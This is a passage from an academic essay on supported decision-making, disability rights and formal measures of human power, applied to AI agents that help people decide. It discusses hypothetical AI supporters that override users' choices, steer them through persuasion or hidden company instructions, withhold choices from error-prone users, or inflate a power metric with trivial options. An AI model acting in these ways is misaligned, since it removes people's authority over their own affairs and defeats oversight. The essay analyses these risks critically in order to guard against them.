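Sesha may have no such capability, in which case Begon's account would give her less than Nussbaum's, under which carers at least know that she should be healthy, have friends and play. Alternatively, a guardian might exercise control for her, but this brings back the difficulty about surrogates, and the guardian would have no list of good functionings to guide the decision. It seems better to combine the two accounts. If a person can express a choice, with any amount of help, others should protect her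 control. If she can't, they should protect the functionings themselves, such as being free from pain and having company, and follow whatever preferences she does show.

The combination depends on someone judging correctly that a person can't express a choice, and people have often been wrong about this. AI might help by detecting patterns in the person's movements or expressions that carers miss. It might also produce fluent sentences and attribute them to the person. If a system reported that Sesha wanted to move house, nobody could ask her whether it was right. Her family could check more modest claims, for instance by playing the song it identified as her preference and watching how she reacts.

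### A list for people who all need help

Both Nussbaum and Begon wrote for societies in which most adults manage most decisions without much help. If machines think better than everyone, even the ablest person will need help to understand a contract as well as the other side's machine does. A list that treated such help as a special arrangement for disabled people would then put the whole of humanity under the special arrangement. Rewritten along Begon's lines, with help as the normal case, some of its entries might read:

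- **Bodily health:** making decisions about one's own body and treatment, with advice one can question and advisers one can replace.
- **Senses, imagination and thought:** choosing how to take in information and express oneself, whether or not most people do it that way.
- **Practical reason:** setting the aims that one's helpers work towards, in light of explanations one can follow, and being able to change those aims.
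- **Affiliation:** deciding whom to be close to, and how much of those relationships to leave to a machine.
- **Control over one's environment:** casting one's own vote and agreeing to one's own contracts, with as much help as one wants, and being able to take back anything one has delegated.

The list would also need a general rule that nobody loses the right to make a decision just because she needs help making it. For anyone who can't express a choice, it would need to set a minimum level of health, company, play and privacy.

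When the landlord proposes new terms, Ana may be unable to assess them as well as her agent can, and the landlord may depend just as much on his. Under the revised list, each of them still decides whether to sign, and each agent has to explain the terms well enough for that decision to be real. People with intellectual disabilities and the courts have argued for decades about how much a person has to understand before a decision counts as their own.

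## Can people keep authority over decisions they cannot make unaided?

Courts and doctors often judge whether someone can make a decision by testing whether they understand the relevant information and appreciate the possible consequences of each choice. Bach and Kerzner, who write about disability law in Canada, point out that many people without disabilities would arguably fail this test for the medical procedures and financial contracts they agree to. These people aren't tested because the test is used only when others doubt a person's mental capacity, for example when a woman with an intellectual disability wants to sign a lease. Anyone who needs an AI agent's help to understand a lease would be in the same position as her, and their authority over the decision would need some basis other than being able to understand it without help.

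### Independence as control

Disabled people in the independent living movement faced a similar problem with everyday tasks. Many needed help to wash, dress or eat, and those who couldn't get it at home often had to live in institutions. The movement redefined independence in response. *Philosophy of Independent Living* (Hasler, 2003) quotes a British definition under which independence "is not necessarily about doing things for yourself" but about controlling your daily life, including who helps you and how. The Independent Living Institute quotes Simon Brisenden's view that independence "is created by having assistance when and how one requires it". *Independent Living and Our Organizations* (Ratzka, 1997) stresses that disabled people want the choices their siblings and neighbours take for granted, not a life in isolation.

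By this standard, a man who can't move his arms but tells an assistant what to cook and when to get him up is more independent than a man who dresses himself in a care home that sets his bedtime. Begon's proposal to protect control over each area of life rests on a similar idea. But helping someone decide is riskier than helping him cook, because whoever explains the options can influence which one he picks. Brisenden's definition covers both kinds of help, since he denied that independence depends on physical or intellectual capacity. Hasler acknowledges that, in practice, British services rarely offered independent living to people they classed as having "severe" learning difficulties.

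Relational accounts of autonomy explain how a decision can still be a person's own when she has help making it. On these accounts, people learn to run their lives through relationships and continue to depend on them, as when someone talks through a job offer with a friend. CQL's *Supported Decision Making in the United States* (2017) identifies the same view as the basis for supported decision-making, in which a person gets help to decide but keeps the legal authority to do so. Relationships can also weaken autonomy. A wife who has learned never to contradict her husband may have every legal right and feel content, yet run very little of her own life. Anyone applying a relational account therefore has to consider what kind of dependence a person is in, particularly whether she can question her helper, ignore the advice or go to somebody else.

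### The dignity of risk

A person with authority over her life will sometimes use it badly. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses a standard term of the time), Perske (1972) argued that protecting people from every mistake also harms them. He ran an association for disabled children in Omaha and had toured services in Denmark and Sweden. In Stockholm, young people with intellectual disabilities had to find their own way to a city-centre youth club before they could become full members. The organisers sometimes took them to an unfamiliar district and left them to ask strangers the way home. In a Swedish workshop, a 19-year-old with Down syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed his hand.

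Perske thought that people who never face ordinary risks develop less and lose some of their sense of dignity, and that others think less of them. He described an American institution where two teenage residents had to wait for official approval to join the search for a lost boy, whom they then found. He wrote that there could be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". His evidence consists of stories, and he doesn't count how many people got hurt. He asked only for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to what each person could do.

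Human carers can't watch everything, so even an overprotected person makes some mistakes. An AI agent that handles a person's money and messages could prevent far more of them. If the agent usually judges better than the person does, almost any choice she makes against its advice will look risky. An agent designed to block risky choices would then stop her from acting when she disagrees with it.

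### Legal capacity for everyone

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interprets this article in *General comment No. 1* (2014). Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to exercise them with legal effect, for instance by selling a house. Mental capacity means decision-making skill, which varies between people and with circumstances.

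The Committee found that most of the governments whose reports it had examined took away people's legal capacity when they judged that those people lacked mental capacity. Some relied on a diagnosis, some on whether a decision seemed likely to turn out badly, and some on a test of whether the person could understand and weigh the relevant information. The Committee rejects all three methods. It objects to the test of understanding because authorities apply it to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and because they presume that they can accurately assess the inner workings of the mind.

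Neither objection would be enough to rule out testing by a very capable AI system. A government could remove the discrimination by having the system test everybody, and its predictions of who will choose badly might be accurate. More basically, the Committee claims that people have legal capacity simply because they are human. If that is right, a more accurate test can show how much help a person needs but can't justify taking the decision away from her.

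Article 12 also requires states to provide access to support, which might be a trusted friend, a sign language interpreter, a bank that explains its accounts in plain language, or a plan written in advance. Supporters must follow the person's "will and preferences" instead of what they believe to be in her best interests. If a man wants to spend his savings on a trip to watch his football team, a guardian asks whether the trip is good for him, while a supporter makes sure he knows what else the money could pay for and then helps him book the trip.

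Substituted decision-making is the opposite arrangement, in which someone else decides. The 2014 text defined it by three features: the person loses legal capacity, others can appoint a decision-maker against her will, and that decision-maker follows her supposed best interests. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 Corrigendum* (2018) changed the "and" joining these features to "or". This made the definition much wider, and it now covers even a court-imposed representative who follows the person's wishes. The Committee wants states to abolish all such arrangements and does not consider it enough to offer support alongside them. It still held this position in 2025, when it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and every other form of substituted decision-making (reproduced in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

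### How an agreement works in Ireland

Ireland's 2015 law on assisted decision-making offers several levels of help, and a public body, the Decision Support Service, has overseen them since April 2023. The Decision Support Service's *About the DSS* illustrates the decision-making assistance agreement with Breda, a widow who has some memory problems and sometimes struggles with information about her finances. Her daughter Mary becomes her assistant. Guides from the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Types of decision-making arrangements*, Echo Live's *What is assisted decision-making?* and legalblog.ie's *Decision Making Assistant* together describe these steps:

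1. Breda chooses which decisions she wants help with and appoints someone she trusts.
2. The agreement gives Mary legal authority to help with those decisions and no others.
3. When a decision comes up, Mary helps Breda get the relevant information, such as a bank statement.
4. Mary explains the information and what Breda might want to consider.
5. Mary finds out what Breda wants and helps her communicate it.
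6. Breda decides, with Mary's help if she needs it.
7. Mary tries to make sure that the bank, or whoever else is involved, carries out the decision.

If Breda decides to lend her nephew €2,000, Mary can tell her that he never repays anyone. If Breda still wants to make the loan, Mary has to help her make it.

In the great majority of arrangements on the Irish register, somebody else may end up making the person's decisions. According to the Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*, over 7,000 arrangements have been registered. They include more than 5,000 enduring powers of attorney, in which people choose someone to decide for them if they lose capacity, and over 2,000 orders that let a representative make decisions. The figures leave out informal help, which is probably far more common.

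### What the evaluations found

Among American adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities who used public services in 2014–15, 8% had a guardian in Louisiana and 84% in Missouri. People's abilities can't plausibly differ that much between two states. Pell and Mulkern (2016) cite these figures in *Supported Decision Making Pilot*, their evaluation of a scheme in western Massachusetts that offered an alternative to guardianship.

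Nine adults in the scheme each signed an agreement naming two to ten supporters, such as relatives or the carers they lived with. In a little over a year, the adults used this support for 72 decisions, including 19 about health care and 15 about money. Supporters and care managers reported that all 72 followed the person's wishes. A court ended one man's guardianship. Pell and Mulkern found no abuse or financial exploitation resulting from the scheme.

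These results are encouraging, but the conditions were very favourable. All nine participants had volunteered, communicated mainly by speaking, and already had people involved in their lives. The study had no comparison group. Only six participants could name someone they would tell if they wanted to replace a supporter. One care manager, whose job included checking on five of the participants, was also a supporter for three of those five.

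The written agreements mattered little. Participants showed one to an outsider only once, as proof of address at a motor vehicle office. This fits Kohn's (2021) argument that people don't need legal permission to get help with decisions, although many legislatures have passed statutes meant to permit it.

Israel has tried the approach on a larger scale, with less supervision than its designers intended. Rimon-Greenspan and Koren (2026), in *Family Members Serving as Decision-Making Supporters*, surveyed 2,054 people online, including 1,178 supporters whom courts had appointed. Only 11% of these supporters had attended a guidance meeting after their appointment, and only 25% had financial safeguards, such as restrictions on a bank account. Of the 448 who were also guardians, about half had difficulty telling the two roles apart. The survey didn't include the people receiving support, so it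 can't show whether they got what they wanted. *Supported Decision Making*, the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's evaluation of a smaller Israeli scheme that used volunteers, included interviews with people receiving support and concluded that the scheme helped them exercise their autonomy. But about half of the 28 volunteers who answered a survey had no training beforehand, and volunteers often failed to report what they did.

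There are stronger studies of a somewhat different practice in mental health care. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviewed 140 articles about helping patients take part in planning their treatment. In three recent randomised trials, patients who had help writing a crisis plan had fewer involuntary admissions than those who received usual care, but an earlier trial found no difference. Only one of the seven studies that compared quality of life with a control group found a significant improvement. The review also includes shared decision-making, in which patient and clinician decide together, so many of these patients didn't have the final say.

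The American Bar Foundation's *Mapping Disabled Justice Empirical Research Towards a People Centered Approach* (2026) still lists the efficacy of supported decision-making as an open question. In the Brookdale Center for Healthy Aging's *Demonstration Projects & Evaluation*, evaluators of a New York programme write that they are studying how to expand supported decision-making, not whether it works. The evidence shows that some people with intellectual disabilities can keep their legal authority and use it with help, but not how often this would go badly for people with fewer friends.

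### Influence, unknown wishes and emergencies

A supporter can take over a decision that is still recorded as the person's own. The Committee requires safeguards against undue influence, which it identifies by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. Checking for these signs can miss cases like one in the Massachusetts pilot, where a man wanted to go back to his old high school for games that involved riding tricycles. His mother wanted him to do something more suited to his age, and asked a service coordinator to help him join activities such as the Special Olympics. Nobody threatened or deceived him, but it isn't clear that he chose the new activities.

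Another participant asked her supporters to help her eat less, but she also wanted to overeat. When they argued with her about food, they were supporting one of her wishes against another. "Will and preferences" doesn't specify which wish to follow in such a conflict, so a supporter has to ask her, preferably when she isn't hungry, which one she wants help with.

Defenders reply that guardians can abuse their position too, and that several supporters can keep watch on one another. One supporter in the pilot said that if someone claimed a woman wanted to sell her van, two other people could check with her. The Committee would also let outsiders challenge a supporter who seemed to be ignoring the person's wishes. These are good reasons to prefer support to guardianship, but such checks work better against theft than against steady pressure from a loving mother.

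When serious efforts to learn a person's wishes have failed, the Committee tells others to act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences. For Kittay's daughter Sesha, this could affect a choice between a home with better medical equipment and one where people play music every evening. Someone following her best interests might choose the equipment without considering the music, while someone interpreting her preferences has to take account of how she responds to music. But another person still makes the decision, and calling this support obscures that.

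Kúld, Frielink and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages and disadvantages of self-determination support strategies*, asked 10 relatives and 13 professionals about supporting self-determination in people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities. Over four rounds, the group agreed on 72 of 79 themes, and the advantages they reported included mutual trust and learning from each other. Their agreement suggests that experienced carers can describe what this support involves, but it can't confirm that they interpret a particular person correctly.

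The Committee's position is hardest to apply in emergencies, because it demands respect for people's decisions even in a crisis and rejects all forced treatment. Doctors can act on the best interpretation of what an unconscious woman would want, because she has refused nothing. It is harder to know what to do when a man in a psychotic crisis refuses a treatment he has always welcomed. The Committee's answer is for people to plan ahead and decide for themselves when their plans take effect. This helps the man only if he has made a plan and the hospital follows it. In one study that Francis and colleagues reviewed, 4 of 13 people who went into hospital with a crisis plan were coerced in ways their plans had explicitly rejected.

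An absolute ban on forced treatment is hard to defend if the patient will die within hours and his refusal contradicts everything he has said before. But London and Heidari's case of the man on the wrong train doesn't justify much force here, because forced treatment is a far heavier burden than the intervention in that case. An exception for imminent death would also not affect his authority over his money, home or later treatment.

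### An empowerment target based on support

An AI system following this approach would leave each person's authority over her own affairs intact, however much help she needed, and help her use it. The Committee's conditions for human support can be adapted into requirements that developers could test:

| Requirement | What the AI system must do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Final say | Explain the options in a way she can follow, then carry out her lawful choice | Have users pick the option the system ranks lower, and count how often it stalls or keeps arguing |
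| Right to refuse help | Stop when she asks, without making her affairs unmanageable | Switch it off for a week and see whether she can cope, with other help if she wants it |
| Choice of supporters | Work with the people and rival systems she chooses, and share only what she permits | Transfer her records to a competitor's system and check that nothing important is missing |
| Will and preferences | Work towards her aims, and tell her when it is guessing at them | Give it two users with the same income and different aims, and compare its advice |
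| Independent safeguards | Keep records that someone outside the company can inspect and challenge | Plant an instruction that favours the company, and see whether the inspector finds it |

None of these requirements depends on how well she reasons. The Committee likewise wants people to get support without passing a mental capacity assessment, and calls for new ways to measure their support needs. The *Supported Decision‐Making Inventory* (2026) tests Catalan and Spanish versions of one such measure, which could give developers a starting point.

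Recent work on AI helpers gives some reasons to want them. The title of *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026), a study of parents' views on technology for adults with intellectual disabilities, expresses a worry that human support often can't relieve. *Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025) notes that many disabled people still have few chances to choose for themselves, and that technology often doesn't suit their needs. Israel's volunteer scheme had trouble finding supporters for Arab and Russian-speaking users. This would be a much smaller problem for a system that speaks Arabic and Russian.

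*Cripping AI* (2026) is more cautious. It proposes building AI around disabled people's own knowledge and recommends keeping human help available for when a system fails. It also warns that personalised systems often create extra work for disabled users, who must collect the data and tune the model. An AI supporter that took hours to train would be a poor substitute for a sister who already knows what the person means by "the usual".

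*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) presents ACPAgent, a prototype that lets people train an agent on their views about future medical care, in case they lose the capacity to decide. The researchers ask whether such an agent should support the person's decisions, act as her proxy or do something in between. Under the target above, the agent could help her prepare while she can still decide, and later provide evidence of what she would want. Letting it decide would substitute its decision for hers. If she had changed her mind since training it, the agent might also confidently report a wish she no longer had.

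### Where an AI supporter differs from a human one

Human supporters influence people too, but an AI supporter may be far more persuasive. It can draw on years of someone's messages, tailor every explanation to her and never lose patience. It could change her mind without any of the signs that the Committee associates with undue influence.

A developer could measure how much a system's recommendations determine users' choices by finding two options that suit users equally well and recommending one at random. If 80% of users chose the first option when the system recommended it, and 30% did when it recommended the other, the recommendation would determine the choice for about half of them. This might be harmless, since people sensibly let advice settle a tie, but it becomes a loss of authority when whoever controls the recommendation gains from the result.

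The company behind an AI supporter could often gain from a user's decision, for example by taking a fee from a bank or a letting agency. Pell and Mulkern list freedom from conflicts of interest among the values of supported decision-making, although human supporters don't always have it. Mary may inherit whatever Breda doesn't spend, but Breda knows that and can allow for it when Mary advises her against a cruise. Users of an AI system usually can't see what its developer has told it to favour.

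Having several supporters also gives less protection if they are all AI systems. The three people who could check on the sale of a van had separate memories and motives. Three agents running on the same model could make the same mistake, and agents from one company could share the same hidden instruction. At least one supporter should therefore be a person or a system from an independent provider. The people who would gain most from an AI supporter often have nobody else to ask, and so nobody to notice if it starts steering them. They have the greatest need for an inspector who is independent of the company.

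The number of decisions is a more ordinary problem. Participants in Massachusetts averaged eight supported decisions each in a little over a year, and an AI agent might make eight in a morning. If it asked for approval every time, its user would soon approve every request without reading it. She can keep the final say only by giving the agent standing instructions about which bills to pay, how much to spend and what it must always ask about. The agent should ask by default about anything important or hard to undo, and she should be able to change the instructions without having to persuade it.

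Ana's arrangement is currently closer to a power of attorney than to Breda's agreement with Mary, because the agent decides and Ana reviews some of the results afterwards. She can leave her bills to it, but she still needs to decide about the landlord's letter herself, as she did under the capabilities approach. If she wants to pay more than the flat is worth because she likes her neighbours, the agent can advise against it but should then accept the terms for her. Her off switch gives her a right to refuse help, but she may find it hard to use if the agent holds all her records and nobody else knows her affairs. She also needs a second supporter she chooses herself, and someone outside the company who can check whether the agent has been working for her.

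## Can human power be measured without deciding which goals matter?

An AI agent that consults its user about important decisions needs a way to tell which ones are important. Some researchers have tried to identify them without a list of central capabilities, by treating power as a feature of a person's situation. A machine would calculate this power from the actions open to her and their results, much as it could count the squares a chess piece can reach. If this worked, an AI system could protect people's power without anyone having to decide which capabilities matter more.

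### Counting what a person's actions can change

The best-known measure of this kind comes from research on animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one quantity that would cover a bacterium's need for sugar, a chimpanzee's for status and a person's for money. They thought each of these brings more options. Players of the board game Othello had also noticed that the player with more available moves is usually better off.

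Simply counting actions doesn't work, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a quantity from communication theory, where engineers calculate how much a received signal could reveal about the signal sent. Channel-capacity empowerment treats a person's actions (A) as the signal sent and what she later senses (S) as the signal received:

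channel-capacity empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of mixing her actions, of MI(A; S)

MI stands for mutual information, the average amount, in bits, that one learns about A by observing S. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures how much she could influence, whatever she actually does.

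If every action has one result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. A later survey, also called *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), illustrates this with a maze in which a simulated agent can move one square north, east, south or west, or stay put. In the open, it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a dead end, it can only step back or stay, which gives 1 bit. It has 0 bits if it is walled in on all sides.

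The formula's main attraction is that it doesn't mention goals. Salge and colleagues point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and would rather be rich, healthy and free whatever their plans. But the formula also counts influence that nobody has a use for. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes, which raises its score even if the flash is useless. Conversely, a system maximising the score won't seek a state that somebody wants unless that state leaves many options open.

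*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to AI programming assistants. The researchers train an assistant to write code only while the next stretch is predictable, and then stop. Predictable code involves little choice, so the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it, and she still makes the design decisions. The assistant doesn't need to know what she is building. This method would be riskier for Ana's letters. If nearly all tenants accept a rent increase, the assistant could predict "I accept the new terms" and write it, making the decision for her.

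### Learning a person's goal or counting her possible goals

Researchers working on assistance games take the opposite approach and have the assistant learn what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), someone building with blocks has one of two shapes in mind, and the robot has to infer which from her moves. Early assistance games had at most about ten possible goals, while *AssistanceZero*'s environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

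An assistant that knows what someone wants can be very useful, but Heitzig and Potham object that people's goals change and that the same behaviour often fits several goals. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues, more fundamentally, that if some values can't be compared on a common scale, there is no single "true" reward for the assistant to discover. An empowerment target faces a further problem, because an assistant that is certain of today's goal has little reason to keep open options its user might want next year.

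Heitzig and Potham's measure, goal-attainment power, refers to goals without asking which one a person has. For every goal on a list of possible goals, the AI system estimates how well she would do if she pursued it. They call this estimate C and calculate it as follows:

- If she has already reached the goal, C is 1.
- If events have ended without her reaching it, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is the average of its possible values at the next step, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1.

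C is therefore her chance of success, reduced for delay. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a goal that she is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. Her individual power, I, combines the values for all the goals:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2.

Suppose a traveller can choose between a train that certainly goes to the coast and one that certainly goes to the mountains. Ignoring delay, her goal-attainment power is log₂ (1² + 1²), which is 1 bit. Now suppose she chooses between two coin tosses. One sends her to the coast or the mountains, and the other to a lake or a city. Whichever place she wants, she can pick the right toss and have a 50% chance of getting there, so her power is log₂ (4 × (½)²), which is 0 bits. Channel-capacity empowerment is 1 bit in both cases,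 because her destination reveals which option she picked. Goal-attainment power is lower in the second case because she can't count on reaching any of the four places.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* tested an earlier version in a small simulated world. A locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach, and only the robot could open it. The robot had no information about which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, because opening the door gave her access to every square beyond it.

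### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from seven axioms, or basic requirements:

| Requirements | What they force |
|---|---|
| Only the values of C matter, not which goals they belong to. Power rises smoothly with each C, goals with unchanged values don't affect comparisons, and unreachable goals add nothing. | Transform each C, add up the results, then transform the total |
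| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The first transformation must give extra weight to high values of C |
| Discounting every C by the same factor never changes which situation is better | The first transformation must be C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over independent parts of life adds up | The second transformation must be a logarithm |

The last requirement is easy to check. Someone who can choose any of four dinners has 2 bits of power, and someone who can choose either of two films has 1 bit. Someone who can make both choices has eight possible evenings, which is 3 bits.

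Other parts of the measure are pragmatic choices. The axioms for C allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest. Their main argument for setting ζ to 2 is symmetry. A person who can choose any of four outcomes with certainty has 2 bits of power. If one of the four will happen at random whatever she does, each C is ¼ and her power is log₂ (4 × 1/16), or −2 bits. This symmetry isn't much evidence about how people value reliability.

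The proof rests on axioms that contain value judgements. Under the first axiom, it makes no difference which goals a person can reach. The proof therefore can't show that a measure of power should be neutral between goals, because it assumes this.

The preference for reliability is also debatable. Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of becoming a nurse if she tries and a 10% chance of becoming a published novelist. The squares of these chances add up to 0.37. If an AI system raised her chance of becoming a nurse to 65% but ended her chance of publishing a novel, the total would rise to 0.42. Some people would accept that trade and others would hate it, but a system maximising this measure would make it for everyone.

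### Nine bits and no way into the room

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how the two measures are related. They connect them through goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove a chain of bounds:

1. Goal-attainment power sets a minimum for goal revelation. If a person would usually reach whichever goal she pursued, and no outcome satisfies two goals, an observer can usually tell her goal from the outcome.
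2. Goal revelation can't exceed the information that passes from her actions to events, because her goal affects the world only through what she does.
3. That information can't exceed channel-capacity empowerment, which is the most her actions could carry.

High goal-attainment power therefore guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation and channel capacity. The reverse doesn't hold, as two examples show.

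In the first, a person has three moves and wants to enter one of four rooms. A robot can either block the doors and leave a board of seven switches working, or open the doors and disable the switches. If it blocks the doors, she can flip one switch or wait at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of events, or 9 bits. If it opens the doors, she can enter any of the four rooms on her first, second or third move, or never enter one, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. A robot maximising channel-capacity empowerment would therefore block the doors, although she could then reach none of her goals.

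Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole sequences of events, whereas the original measure usually counts only final states. The switches score higher on both measures. Three moves can produce 64 patterns of switches (6 bits), but only five final positions for the person (2.32 bits).

In the second example, an interface lets a person reach either of two goals 90% of the time. Then someone swaps the connections, so that trying for one goal produces the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But she now never gets what she wants, so each C falls from 0.9 to zero.

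Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each containing 50 situations with eight possible actions and five possible outcomes. The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 situations. The situation with the most channel-capacity empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The situation with the most goal revelation also had the highest guaranteed minimum, which comes from goal-attainment power, in 41.8%. They compare these rates to a coin flip, but this understates the agreement because random picks from 50 situations would match only 2% of the time. The simulation had no useless switches or swapped connections, either of which could remove the agreement completely.

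Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a related way to monitor AI systems after release. A company could compare how often its users achieve their goals with how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random. If the rates were 80% and 20%, goal revelation would have to be at least 1.2 bits. The company would also have to check that the first rate was higher, because a system that consistently thwarted its users would produce a positive figure too. They advise against training systems on this figure because that would corrupt the measurement. Collecting it also requires knowing what each user was trying to do, which these measures were designed not to need.

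### How human error changes what the system does

Channel-capacity empowerment assumes that a person makes perfect use of her options, so a system maximising it would offer her as many as possible. Goal-attainment power depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that using such a model leads an AI system to limit the options it offers.

Suppose each option on a menu satisfies a different goal, and a user is 20 times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other one. A longer menu covers more goals, but she also picks the wrong option more often. With ζ at 2, the score is highest with about 19 options. She would then get what she wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 95% on a menu of two, yet the longer menu scores 2.4 bits and the shorter one 0.9. That trade-off might be reasonable for choosing a film, but it would be terrible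 for choosing surgery. Setting ζ to 3 would shorten the highest-scoring menu to about ten options and raise her success rate to about 70%.

Human error also gives the system a reason to ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants a robot to do either A or B but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, C is 0.89 for each goal, with a discount of 0.99 per step. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers don't match, C rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers C slightly, because it adds delay and she might fail to confirm a correct order. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. It would also tend to commit in advance to how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

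Worryingly, taking a choice away from people who often make mistakes or are often misread can raise their score under the same formula. Suppose a woman chooses between tea and juice by moving her eyes, and a device reads her choice correctly two times out of three. Her power over the choice is log₂ (2 × (⅔)²), or −0.17 bits. If her carers always gave her tea, the score would be 0 bits, because one goal would be certain and the other impossible. A system maximising the measure would therefore do better by taking the choice away. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula whenever a person choosing between two options would get what she wants less than about 71% of the time. With ζ at 1.2, the cut-off would be 56%, so the value of ζ can determine who gets a choice.

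Better support also raises the score. If the device asked her to confirm each choice once, C would rise to about 0.77, and offering the choice would score higher than always serving tea. A clearer explanation or a better eye-tracker could have the same effect. But where nothing raises her success rate enough, always serving tea still scores higher, while the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would leave the decision with her. A designer using the measure would need a separate rule that no one loses a choice because she makes it unreliably.

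### Who decides how rational a person is?

The AI system has to estimate how often a person's actions fail to serve her goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a model that mixes habit with imperfect reasoning, and they note that the system could estimate parts of it from observation. These estimates would make the measure depend partly on a person's tested ability, although it was meant to concern her opportunities. The system would give shorter menus and more requests for confirmation to a person it judged error-prone. Carter's idea of opacity respect also rules out keeping this kind of running estimate of her judgement.

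A low estimate of someone's abilities can be hard to correct. Someone whose carers always give her tea has no opportunity to show that she can choose. High estimates are also risky, and Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which a system relies on a convenient but inaccurate model of people. If a system assumed that users understood a 40-page contract, it would credit them with choices they couldn't really make.

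Mistakes can also be hard to distinguish from unusual goals. A tenant who agrees to pay more than her flat is worth may have misread the letter, or she may want to stay near her friends. A system that has no assumptions about her goals can't infer which from the choice alone. Asking her to confirm would catch many misreadings and still respect her decision. If the system instead lowered its estimate of her rationality whenever she made a surprising choice, it would penalize her for having uncommon tastes.

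### Who chooses the list of possible goals?

Goal-attainment power gives the right answer about the rooms and switches only because someone has decided that entering a room is a possible goal and producing a particular pattern of switches isn't. If every final state counted as a goal, the person could reach 64 goals with the doors blocked and only five with them open, so a system maximising her goal-attainment power would block the doors too.

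Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. But this only moves the decision about which goals matter into the system's model of the world. The switches outnumber the rooms if the model records each switch separately, but not if it records only whether she has touched the board. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. A model that records only whether the room is clean already contains a judgement about what matters.

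A separate list is also easy to distort. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may appear in many more variations than others. Suppose a list contains two goals about Ana's home, staying in her flat and moving to another, and many about the background picture on her phone. At first she can reach both housing goals and eight of the picture goals, for a total of 10. If her agent decides that she will stay and makes two more pictures available, the total rises to 11. Her measured power increases even though she can no longer choose where she lives.

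Even if nobody cheats, a system optimised to raise its score would tend to add trivial options, because software can generate new pictures far more easily than new flats. Deriving the list from a language model, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, might leave out many of these trivial options. It would also favour the goals that people write about most, and could easily miss those of someone like Sesha, who doesn't write at all.

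Equal weights are easier to defend than the phone example suggests. Health, money, free movement and honest information help with a very wide range of goals, so protecting them raises many values of C at once. An AI system could protect these things without knowing anyone's plans, as the robot with the key did. Equal weights also prevent a developer from quietly giving less weight to goals it dislikes. They work much less well for things that matter for only a few goals. One vote rarely decides an election, so taking away a person's vote would barely affect her chance of getting the government she wants.

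Channel-capacity empowerment leaves goals out, but this doesn't avoid the problem of deciding which ones matter. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) links it to average success across goals, but the link requires assuming that rewards are spread uniformly over the states of the world. People don't value states uniformly. Ana cares a great deal about a few facts about her home and friends, and hardly at all about most states of her phone.

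Heitzig and Potham describe a compromise in which the system starts with equal weights and gradually shifts them towards the goals a person seems to have. This would help with the phone pictures, but it would also bring back the difficulties of assistance games. If the system learned quickly, it would soon neglect goals she hadn't yet shown any interest in. A slower alternative would be to let people set broad weights themselves, for example by saying that decisions about their home matter more than decisions about their phone. That is sensible, but it requires people to decide which goals matter.

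### Ana's power over the landlord's letter

The measure is more useful for a single decision, where the possible outcomes are few and easy to list. Suppose Ana could accept her landlord's new terms, ask for a lower rent, ask for a shorter lease or move out, and the landlord would agree to either request. If her agent picks the reply it thinks best, regardless of what she wants, one outcome is certain and the other three are impossible. Her power over the outcome is then 0 bits, however good the agent's choice is.

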